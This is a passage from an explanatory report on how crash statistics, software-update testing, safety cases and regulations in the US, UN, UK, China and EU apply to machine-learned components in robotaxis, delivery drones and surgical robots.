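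Empty cars also lower the injury count. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied the more severe crashes of driverless cars from several companies. People were hurt in 28% of these crashes, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles. Empty cars reduce the share of crashes that injure someone without changing how often cars crash. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that its airbag crashes have fallen as much as its injury crashes.

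Jang compared the mix of crash types rather than their rate, so he did not need mileage data. Driverless cars had a much smaller share of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, which fits Waymo's own figures. He used a language model to classify the crash narratives, which the companies write themselves. The model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. Jang therefore used the contact records to identify these crashes.

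Miller (2026) disputes a claim by the group Impact NYC that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but significantly more crashes that cause serious injury or death. Waymo's count works out at about 1.1 of these serious crashes per 100 million miles. If both that count and the claim were right, New York's for-hire drivers would seriously injure or kill people about as rarely as US drivers kill people, which is implausible. The group may have defined serious injury differently.

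Koopman thinks that Waymo's claims are overstated and that it will take years to learn how robotaxis affect safety overall. The IIHS and insurance results are strong evidence against this view for injuries, but he is right about deaths for now. He also argues that Waymo's record does not apply to other companies, and the data support him. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other operator because the others publish little or no mileage, so there is no equivalent figure for Tesla's robotaxis. A rate for Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving would not be comparable, because it would measure the software together with a driver who may or may not be attentive.

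Being better than the average driver is also a modest standard. Teoh and colleagues note that the human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

### What a rate per mile can hide

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still fail a particular requirement. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, shortly before the series of school bus violations that led to a recall and a recall query. None of those violations injured anyone, so they did not affect the injury rate.

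Even a collision might hardly have changed the overall injury crash rate. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally passes one bus in 100, and hits a child in one of every 10,000 illegal passes. In 100 million miles it would pass 100 buses illegally, and the expected number of injured children would be 0.01. At Waymo's overall rate, there would be about 67 injury crashes over the same distance. No one could detect the bus problem from that total, even though a car that illegally passes one bus in 100 fails the requirement.

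Engineers therefore have to count failures per encounter. Waymo's total mileage rose from 127 million miles in September 2025, according to The Argument, to 170.7 million at the end of December. At that pace, its cars drove nearly 60 million miles between mid-September and mid-January, well above the 34 million that NHTSA's figure of two million a week would give. School districts reported about 30 violations in those four months. That is about five failures per 1,000 encounters if the cars met a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, or about five per 10,000 if they met one every 1,000 miles. Koopman estimates that their record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, but does not show the calculation, while the rough count per mile given earlier favours Waymo. Only encounter counts for both Waymo's cars and human drivers could resolve the disagreement.

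One of Koopman's readers objected that almost everyone commits minor traffic violations every day, and that many fewer deaths may justify self-driving cars being worse in a few rare situations. That would be a good argument against banning the cars, but it does not justify leaving a defect that the maker can fix without losing the other benefits. Society also cannot judge whether the tradeoff is fair until someone has measured it.

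An average can also hide poor performance in other conditions. Jang cites a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, who matched 2,100 crashes of cars with automation to 35,113 crashes of human-driven cars. The automated cars had fewer accidents in most situations but 5.25 times as many at dawn and dusk. The data included both driverless cars and cars with driver assistance, so the finding is not specific to robotaxis. It still gives engineers a reason to count encounters at dawn and dusk separately.

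Counting violations per encounter also makes testing quicker. By the formula, 3,000 encounters with stopped buses without a violation would support a claim that the violation rate is below one in 1,000. A fleet that meets one stopped bus every 10,000 miles would need to drive 30 million miles, about a tenth of the distance needed for a similar claim about deaths.

### Why an update weakens earlier evidence

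Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions. It argues that separating them by version would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison, that most of the miles are recent, and that researchers routinely pool several makers' versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Koopman objects that if the school bus violations were new in autumn 2025, the earlier safe miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the cars would behave around buses.

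The pooled record is good evidence that Waymo's process usually produces safe releases, but weaker evidence that the current release is safe. Waymo's total mileage rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million six months later, or about 3.9 million miles a week. At that rate, a version used for eight weeks would cover about 31 million miles. Human drivers would have about 6.5 crashes with serious injury or death over that distance, so a version with none would very probably be safer. But they would have only about 0.7 fatal crashes, so the absence of fatal crashes would be weak evidence that the version causes fewer of them.

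Updates to learned components are especially hard to assess, because retraining can change a network's outputs on inputs that the engineers did not mean to affect. Training reduces the average error, so it may introduce new mistakes on some inputs while fixing more mistakes on others.

In this invented example, engineers run an old and a new network on the same 100,000 recorded encounters.

| | New network right | New network wrong |
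|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 95,500 | 1,500 |
| Old network wrong | 2,500 | 500 |

The update raises accuracy from 97% to 98%, which cuts errors by a third, but 1,500 of the remaining 2,000 errors are new. The company may have protected against the old errors, for instance by keeping its cars off certain roads, and those precautions will not cover the new ones. The update is probably still worthwhile if the new errors are scattered at random, but not if most of them involve children near buses.

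Researchers call the cases in the top right-hand cell negative flips and count them by running both versions on the same labelled examples. They can reduce negative flips by training the new network with an extra penalty for errors on examples that the old one got right. But a heavy penalty keeps the new network close to the old one, so it corrects fewer of the old network's mistakes.

It is not publicly known whether retraining caused either of the clearest regressions described earlier, the ones in Waymo's school bus release and in the update that made Amazon's drones misjudge their height.

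### Testing a new version before and during release

#### Regression suites

A regression suite is a collection of recorded or constructed situations that every new version has to pass. After an incident, engineers add it and variations on it to the suite, so that they notice if a later update brings back the same fault.

A test suite covers only what somebody thought to include. Passing 500 school bus scenes would support a failure rate below 0.6% if the scenes were a random sample of those the cars will encounter, but engineers usually pick scenes that caused trouble before. If they also adjust the software until it passes, the suite gradually becomes training data. Keeping some scenes hidden from the developers helps prevent this.

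The traffic in a recording also cannot react to the new version. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the car behind it will carry on as recorded, and from that moment the recording no longer represents what would have happened.

#### Simulation

In a simulation, the other road users can react, and engineers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times with small changes. They can then estimate the overall failure rate as

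Σ (how often a situation occurs × chance of failure in that situation).

Simulating mainly the dangerous situations saves a great deal of computing, but the risk estimate then depends on knowing how often those situations really occur. If children run out from between vehicles once every 20,000 miles and the simulation assumes once every 100,000, the estimate for that hazard will be a fifth of what it should be, however long the simulation runs. He et al. warn that differences between simulated and real conditions can lead engineers to underestimate risk.

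Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers near Phoenix and tested its own software in the drivers' place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about situations in which people die today, but it cannot reveal situations that are easy for people and hard for the software, because people seldom die in those.

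#### Silent running

A company can also test new software on a car that the old version is driving. The new version receives the same live sensor data and calculates what it would do, but its commands go only to a log. Engineers then examine the cases where the two versions' commands differed.

Running the new version alongside the old one, which keeps control of the car, exposes the new version to real weather and traffic without putting anybody at risk. If the new version would have driven away from a stopped bus while the old one waited, the log will record the difference. Waymo has not said whether it tested the August 2025 release this way. The method is less useful for testing what would happen next, because the car never reaches the position in which the new version would have put it. Agreement between the versions is also weak evidence that the new one is safe, since both may have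 missed the same object.

Engineers also have to examine the disagreements. At two million miles a week and one disagreement every 100 miles, a company would have 20,000 cases a week to sort. In a surgical robot, a learned controller could follow a surgeon's operation without acting, but two good surgeons may move an instrument differently, so a disagreement is not necessarily a mistake.

#### Staged release

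In a staged release, the company installs the new version on a few machines first, then on the rest if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a serious fault and shows how the software behaves when it is in control.

Testing an update on a small group of vehicles reveals only common faults. Suppose 100 robotaxis each drive 1,000 miles a week. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the group would have one about every 15 weeks. By the formula, it would have to drive about 4.5 million miles without an injury crash to show the new version was no worse, which would take 45 weeks. Companies update their software much more often than that, so they have to watch for more frequent warning signs, such as hard braking, traffic violations and requests for remote assistance.

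The timing of a trial also matters, because cars testing a new version during the summer holidays will encounter few school buses. Waymo's release with the school bus fault took several weeks to reach wide use, but the first event the company later linked to the fault happened only after the release was widely used.

### Putting a number on a safety argument

Waymo says it checks each candidate release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operations, and that its safety case sets out the reasons for trusting this process. It uses crash statistics as a later check on the process, not as proof that a release is safe enough. Its account does not include thresholds for the criteria.

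Some researchers want safety cases to include a calculated degree of confidence. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, calculated one for an uncrewed aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a conventional controller steers. To meet the requirement, the aircraft must stay within two metres of the centreline.

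The method divides the width of the runway into nine bands and keeps a probability that the aircraft is in each. At every step it updates the probabilities from the aircraft's previous position, the network's estimates, the latest image and a check for unfamiliar images. If an image looks unfamiliar, the method stops relying on it to estimate position. It then adds up the probabilities of the seven bands within two metres of the line. A total of 0.98 means a 98% probability that the system is meeting the requirement at that moment. The aircraft could slow down or stop if the total falls. The method can also project the probabilities a short way ahead, to give warning before the aircraft strays.

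This deals with a whole system, not just its learned part. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2019), calculates the likely size of the network's error. Size alone doesn't determine whether an error is dangerous, because the controller may correct a large error within a second, and a small error can be dangerous if it is always in the same direction.

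The confidence figure is based on flight-simulator data for clear or overcast weather between 7:30 a.m. and 2 p.m., so it is not reliable for a wet runway at night. Asaadi and colleagues include the check for unfamiliar images because learned components are vulnerable to conditions unlike their training data. That check can also fail, and the system may then report high confidence in a wrong position. Asaadi and colleagues also warn that changing the system or its learned components can invalidate a safety case that a regulator has already accepted. After retraining, engineers would have to collect the network's errors again and recalculate the confidence figure.

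Doubt about the assumptions can matter more than anything in the calculation. Suppose a safety case for a delivery drone concludes that it will injure someone once in a million flights. The engineers think there is a 1% chance that one of their assumptions is wrong, and that the true rate would then be one in 1,000. The overall probability of an injury on a given flight is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

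or about 11 in a million. More than 90% of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Making the drone ten times safer under the original assumptions would reduce the total by only about 8%, whereas halving the doubt about those assumptions would reduce it by about 45%.

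## What standards and laws require in the three sectors

A company has to meet a safety requirement only if a law, permit or approval imposes it. Most documents that deal directly with learned components are voluntary standards. Laws mostly cover the whole machine and rarely distinguish learned software from hand-written code, so a neural network that detects pedestrians usually has to meet the same rules as any other software.

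Several rules address problems that incidents exposed, but that does not show that the incidents prompted the rules, because regulators may have already begun drafting them. A link is documented only if the body that wrote the rule, or an investigator who asked for it, cited the incident as a reason for it.

### Voluntary standards for self-driving cars

Carmakers have long used ISO 26262, a standard on electronic malfunctions. Four newer documents cover hazards that can arise when nothing has broken.

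| Standard | First published | What it asks of a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | 2020 | A safety case for the whole vehicle that also covers training data, the trained model and later changes |
| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | 2022 as a full standard | A search for situations in which the component performs too poorly to be safe |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Safety requirements for the component and its data, with evidence from development through to use |
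| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Evidence that the complete automated driving system (ADS) is safe, including its learned parts |

ISO/PAS 8800 deals most directly with machine learning. Engineers who follow it do much the same work as in the AMLAS method and keep their safety argument up to date after release. The standard does not set a maximum miss rate for a pedestrian detector, so the maker must choose and justify one.

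UL 4600 lists many topics that a safety case must address. It also calls for companies to track measurable signs that the case is wrong. If a safety case assumes that a robotaxi illegally passes no more than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, the company has to count encounters and violations. A higher rate would mean that the case was wrong, even if nobody had been hurt.

None of the four standards binds a company by itself. They gain legal force if a regulator requires them, and a court may treat them as evidence of what a careful maker would have done. UL 4600's requirements fit the lessons of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. The crash may have influenced the drafters, but they cannot have started from the NTSB's report, because UL was already circulating drafts before the NTSB published its findings in November 2019.

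### What followed the NTSB's recommendations after Tempe

The NTSB made six recommendations after the Tempe crash. It asked NHTSA to require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to require developers to submit an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) to encourage other states to do the same. It asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, which sets out who is responsible for finding risks, reducing them and checking that the measures work.

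NHTSA kept the self-assessments voluntary. In 2020 it launched a website where companies could choose to share information about their tests. Its 2021 order requires companies to report crashes, but NHTSA learns of a danger from these reports only after a crash.

NHTSA's later proposal, the *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (AV STEP), came closer to what the NTSB wanted. It would have created a national scheme for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles, but the scheme would still have been voluntary. NHTSA has withdrawn the proposal, citing its reassessment of it, the comments it received and progress on other work. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 26 June 2026.

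Arizona's 2021 law on automated vehicles relies on written statements from companies and a plan for dealing with the police, not on expert review of each application. Uber began building its safety management system before it agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer.

The recommendations document a link between an incident and proposed requirements. Seven years later, the main proposed federal requirement has not become law.

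### US federal law

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves a robotaxi's software before it drives on public roads. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which every carmaker must meet, and can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, even where no standard applies. A recall can therefore cover a fault in a learned planner, but only after someone has found the fault.

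No federal standard yet requires tests of whether an automated driving system (ADS) drives competently. NHTSA began work on such requirements in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). According to *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, NHTSA plans to identify the driving abilities an ADS must have and assess them with objective, repeatable tests. As of July, the agency had not yet proposed a rule.

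NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the rulemaking project before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Sidley doubts it will be done by then. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) presents the project as a response to recent mishaps, including Waymo's drives through construction zones and past school buses. That is plausible, but NHTSA does not mention any particular incident in its own account of the project.

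The effect of crash reports is better established. Between June and December 2025, NHTSA received 517 crash reports involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance. The agency says its contact with the reporting companies had prompted seven recalls and contributed to seven formal investigations by July 2026.

NHTSA has moved faster to remove obstacles to driverless cars. Eight planned rules would adapt ten existing standards, for instance by dropping the requirement for sun visors or a manual brake pedal in cars with no human driver. These changes would set no requirements for the learned software that replaces the driver.

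A car that does not meet an existing standard needs an exemption. NHTSA used to attach a single set of conditions that lasted for the vehicle's life, but now issues an "operational authorization" that it can change, including in response to safety problems. A maker might start with low speeds in a small area and apply to expand as its software improves. This could become a useful check on updates, but it applies only to exempted vehicles, and a robotaxi with ordinary controls that meets every standard does not need an exemption.

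NHTSA is also updating its non-binding technical guidance for the first time since 2017. The topics include remote assistance, interactions with emergency services and what a car does after a crash. These match problems in the Cruise dragging and the San Francisco power cut, but the overlap alone does not show that those incidents influenced the guidance.

The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes several competing proposals, some of which would also reform exemptions.

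### California's permits and 2026 rules

Unlike the federal government, California requires a company to get a permit before it tests or deploys driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend the permit, as it did with Cruise three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. The suspension was certainly a response to the incident, but the DMV was using a power it already had.

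Since July 2026, California's AB 1777 has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies must also provide an emergency telephone line and, within two minutes of a request from officials, direct their cars to leave or avoid an area. The DMV's 2026 rules implement these duties and open the permit system to heavy trucks. The proposed rules also called for companies to submit a safety case.

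The legislature passed the law containing the two-minute duty in 2024, more than a year before the San Francisco power cut in which Waymo's cars blocked junctions, so it was not a response to that failure. The duty seems to fit what happened, but it might not have solved the problem, because telling a car to leave does not help if the car is waiting for a remote agent or stuck behind another robotaxi.

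### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two closely related texts on 24 June 2026. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN Regulation 185 is for places that approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU and Japan, and binds those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the US and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the template, and must give a reason if it decides it cannot.

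The US voted in favour, but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that the country will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, allows six months for objections, so the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a shorter delay of about one month. The European Union already has its own approval rules for automated driving. They require a safety management system, set criteria for judging simulations, and specify data that makers must report once the cars are in use.

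#### What a maker has to show

The UN texts require a maker to show that its ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must present a safety case, run a safety management system that auditors check, and test in simulation, on a track and on real roads. After release, it must monitor its cars and report significant safety events. The cars also need a recorder for safety-related data.

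The draft's performance requirements are broad. One, which Sidley quotes, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The draft sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum miss rate for a detector. According to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

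A maker has some freedom to decide what a competent and careful driver is. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let it model such a driver, define the expected behaviour directly, or combine several methods, with no method preferred. For the Santa Monica collision, one maker might model an alert driver who passes a school queue at 17 mph and brakes promptly. Another might argue that a careful driver would have slowed to 14 mph. The first maker's car would hit the child and the second maker's car would stop, but both makers could claim to have met the same benchmark.

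#### What the UN texts leave open about learned components

Approval authorities may find these arguments hard to judge when a component is machine-learned. According to a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how makers develop safety-critical AI. The UN forum set up a working group on the subject, but the group's reference document is not due until June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The first approvals under Regulation 185 could therefore come before that guidance.

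Updates are another difficulty. Earlier UN draft guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommended that updates from AI functions not significantly change a certified function without new certification. This recommendation is easy to apply when a programmer adds a new manoeuvre, but much harder when engineers retrain a network, because a small rise in average accuracy can hide many new mistakes.

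The UN group expects to amend both texts at least twice, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls for further refinement and warns against treating the rules as definitive validation of the technology.

The duty to report safety events would cover a crash like Cruise's. However, the UN's announcement does not mention the Cruise crash, and the working group started in 2019, four years before it happened.

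### The UK and China

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle will need government authorisation before people can legally use it as a self-driving vehicle. The safety standard must be at least that of a careful and competent human driver. The company behind the vehicle remains responsible for how it drives, and withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame.

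The offence of withholding safety information would fit a case like Cruise's, but the Act does not mention any specific crash. The government plans to start the main authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027. In *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, the law firm Shoosmiths expects the UK to align its detailed rules with the UN's.

China already approves vehicles before sale. Makers must also file over-the-air updates with the industry ministry and get its approval for updates that involve automated driving at Level 3 or above. In December 2025 the ministry approved the first two Level 3 models for use on specified roads, one at speeds up to 50 km/h and the other up to 80 km/h. These speed and road restrictions are binding limits on the operational design domain, whatever kind of software the cars use.

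China has also drafted compulsory standards for driver assistance and for automated driving, which it plans to bring into force in 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN meeting that the national rule on automated driving builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions. China's existing SOTIF standard is only a recommendation.

In April 2025, the ministry told carmakers to limit their claims about automation and test updates properly. It was enforcing a notice it had issued in February, before the fatal Xiaomi crash. The April instruction came 18 days after the crash, which suggests a connection between the two.

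### Drones and learned software in aircraft

The large US drone delivery companies need FAA approval as air carriers, and the agency also reviews changes to their aircraft. It approved Amazon's revised altitude sensing before deliveries resumed in 2025. NHTSA, by contrast, does not normally have a chance to examine a carmaker's update before the carmaker installs it.

The FAA's proposed Part 108, not yet in force as of early December 2026, would replace many individual approvals with standard rules for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December. The FAA's legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December.

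Under the proposal, a maker would declare that its drone meets industry standards that the FAA has accepted. The most important requirements for a learned detector, such as how reliably it must find an obstacle, would therefore mostly be in those standards. Industry standards are easier to update than a federal rule, but the companies that help write them would have a large influence over their own obligations.

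The FAA would require more of companies with heavier drones or larger fleets. A company with up to 100 delivery drones of no more than 55 pounds each could operate under a permit. Amazon's MK30 weighs up to 82 pounds, so Amazon would need an operating certificate, which requires a safety management system. Operators would have to report certain safety events and supply flight data, and makers would have to monitor their drones for unsafe conditions. Outsiders could calculate accident rates if the FAA published the flight totals.

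The main dispute is over right of way. The proposal would, in some circumstances, require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to a drone. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association cited the Tolleson crane strikes in its comment. Comparing a crane to such an aircraft is reasonable because a drone has to detect both with its own sensors, although a stationary crane may be harder for radar to detect.

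An interested group used the incident in its comment to try to change the rule, but this does not show that the FAA accepted the argument. The agency did reopen comments on right of way in January 2026, and Ryan notes that a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. The FAA's response to comments in the final rule may show whether the Tolleson incident affected the rule.

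#### Proposals for machine learning in aviation

Aviation authorities have been slow to accept machine-learning software because they usually have engineers trace every part of an aircraft's code to a written requirement, which can't be done for the millions of adjustable values in a neural network.

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. An applicant would have to define the conditions in which a learned component works, manage its data and show that it performs well on data it was not trained on. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. A delivery drone that avoids obstacles without human involvement would probably need further rules. The proposal is a non-binding general framework, not a response to a particular drone accident.

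The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It extends the tracing of requirements to the data, the training and the trained model. It starts with models that engineers train before use and then freeze, leaving out the harder case of software that keeps learning in flight. The standard would be voluntary unless an authority made it a condition of approval. An authority can also accept it as one way to comply with a binding rule.

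### Surgical robots

#### FDA clearance by comparison

Most surgical robots reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make the new device less safe or effective. Clearance is compulsory, but it often does not require a clinical trial. Version 3 of the TruDi navigation system, for instance, obtained clearance on the basis of bench tests.

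Comparison with an existing device works reasonably well for a new gripper on an old robot. It works less well for a learned function, because two networks with the same purpose and similar average accuracy may fail on different patients. An autonomous robot like SRT-H would probably have no suitable device to compare with, so its maker would have to use a more demanding regulatory route.

The FDA proposed more specific advice for AI in January 2025. Its draft guidance recommends that makers describe the data, keep test data separate from training data, report performance for different groups of patients and plan how to monitor the device in use. These items cover much of what is missing from the public record on TruDi. But even final FDA guidance only makes recommendations, and the draft is not presented as a response to those injuries.

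#### Plans approved in advance for changes

A device maker normally needs new clearance if an update could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which allows specified updates without a new application. The FDA's guidance divides the plan into three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits.

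Suppose a spine robot uses a network to outline vertebrae on a scan, and its maker wants to retrain the network whenever hospitals buy a new model of scanner. The plan might allow this if the outlines stay within 1 mm of an expert's on at least 98% of a fixed set of test scans, and if the new version makes no serious mistake on any scan that the old version outlined correctly. If an update failed either test, the maker could not install it under the plan. Using the network to choose where the screws should go would be a new function outside the plan, so the maker would need to go back to the FDA.

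The second condition detects regressions that an average would hide, but only for the kinds of patient included in the test scans. If none of the scans come from patients with severe scoliosis, the retrained network could become worse for such patients and still pass.

Congress let device makers submit a plan for FDA authorisation so that they could improve devices without repeated applications. Plans are optional, but a maker must follow its authorised plan to avoid a new application. There is no documented link between this option and a surgical accident.

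#### IEC 80601-2-77 and the EU AI Act

The international standard IEC 80601-2-77 covers the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. It addresses hazards such as electric shock and unintended movement but sets no requirements for training data. The standard is voluntary, although a maker can use it as evidence when applying to a regulator. It applies to the kinds of mechanical and electrical fault that dominate reports on surgical robots, but this does not show that those reports shaped it.

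EU medical device law already requires an independent body to approve surgical robots. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, representative data, event logs, human oversight, and suitable accuracy and robustness. These duties will be binding, but the EU postponed them in 2026.

The AI Act's high-risk rules take effect on 2 August 2028 for surgical robots that contain AI covered by those rules, and on 2 December 2027 for separate categories such as AI used in hiring. The Act defines AI by what the software does, so a robot that only reproduces a surgeon's hand movements with conventional code would probably fall outside it. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed regulating medical devices mainly through their own law, which could change how the Act's duties apply to surgical robots.

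Cars and aircraft already follow that route. The AI Act's main high-risk duties do not apply to them directly, but the EU must take those duties into account when it writes rules for each sector.

### How the sectors compare

The table compares the position in the US, where most of the incidents happened.

| | Self-driving cars | Delivery drones | Surgical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | No federal approval of the software; California requires a permit | The FAA approves the operator and reviews the aircraft | The FDA clears the device, usually by comparison |
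| Control of updates | Usually none in advance; NHTSA can seek a recall afterwards | The FAA reviews changes to the approved aircraft | New clearance for significant changes, unless an approved plan covers them |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory for named companies | Depends on severity and the operator's approval | Compulsory for makers and hospitals |
| Independent investigation | The NTSB takes a small number of cases | The NTSB takes accidents above a threshold | No federal equivalent of the NTSB |

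Surgery has the clearest system for controlling updates to learned components, but the weakest arrangements for investigating failures. After the reported TruDi injuries, patients and companies had to argue about the cause in court, with much of the evidence sealed. The situation for cars is nearly the reverse, since Waymo could install the software that drove its cars past school buses without NHTSA's approval, but two federal agencies later investigated.

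Each sector could borrow from the others. If Waymo had needed an advance change plan, it would have had to specify in 2025 how it would test a new method of predicting other road users. The plan would have prevented the regression only if the tests had included stopped school buses. Surgery would benefit from an investigator who could demand the records of an operation and publish the findings.

Advance approval does not guarantee safety. The MK30s that hit the crane were flying with federal approval, and the FDA had cleared TruDi. An approval's reliability depends on which hazards the reviewers consider and what evidence they ask for.

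### Fixed limits or safety arguments

Regulators can set a technical limit that every machine must meet, or ask each maker to argue that its own machine is safe enough. US vehicle standards take the first approach, and the new UN texts mostly take the second.

Supporters of fixed limits value certainty. Morrison said in a Bloomberg interview, reprinted by Claims Journal, that a maker should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Regulators and competitors can repeat a fixed test, and a company cannot pass it with a persuasive document. A fixed limit can also cover learned software without mentioning it. A US standard on automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA adopted in 2024 and now plans to amend, requires cars to brake for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Makers commonly use learned perception to detect pedestrians, but the test measures only whether the car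 stops.

However, a fixed test is weak evidence about rare failures. By the earlier formula for runs without a failure, 20 successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Showing that a car misses fewer than one child in 1,000 would take about 3,000 varied runs without a miss, and engineers could still tune a network to the test without making it safer elsewhere.

Fixed rules also become outdated. NHTSA is now rewriting standards on mirrors, windscreen wipers and brake pedals because they were written on the assumption that every car would have a human driver. A numerical limit set for today's detectors could become too lenient within a few years, or block a safer design that works differently.

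A safety case can cover hazards that a regulator did not foresee, and it can use evidence from millions of miles instead of a few test runs. It also suits learned components because the maker has to explain its data and its plans for updates, which a track test cannot show. AAMVA (2026), which represents the state officials who license drivers and vehicles, supported the UN draft's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

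The weakness of a safety case is that the maker chooses the argument, the thresholds and much of the evidence. An authority without experience of machine learning may not notice that a detector's low miss rate depends on the assumption that errors are independent from one image to the next. If the safety case is confidential, outside experts cannot point this out.

The incidents support using both fixed limits and safety cases. Fixed limits suit familiar dangers where the right behaviour is clear, such as staying stopped for a school bus or staying still after hitting a person. A safety case is better for the many situations that nobody can put into a test, provided that the regulator can examine the data and require the company to report failures per encounter. NHTSA has already asked Waymo for the number of school bus encounters, so it could limit the rate of violations as well as require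 a track test.
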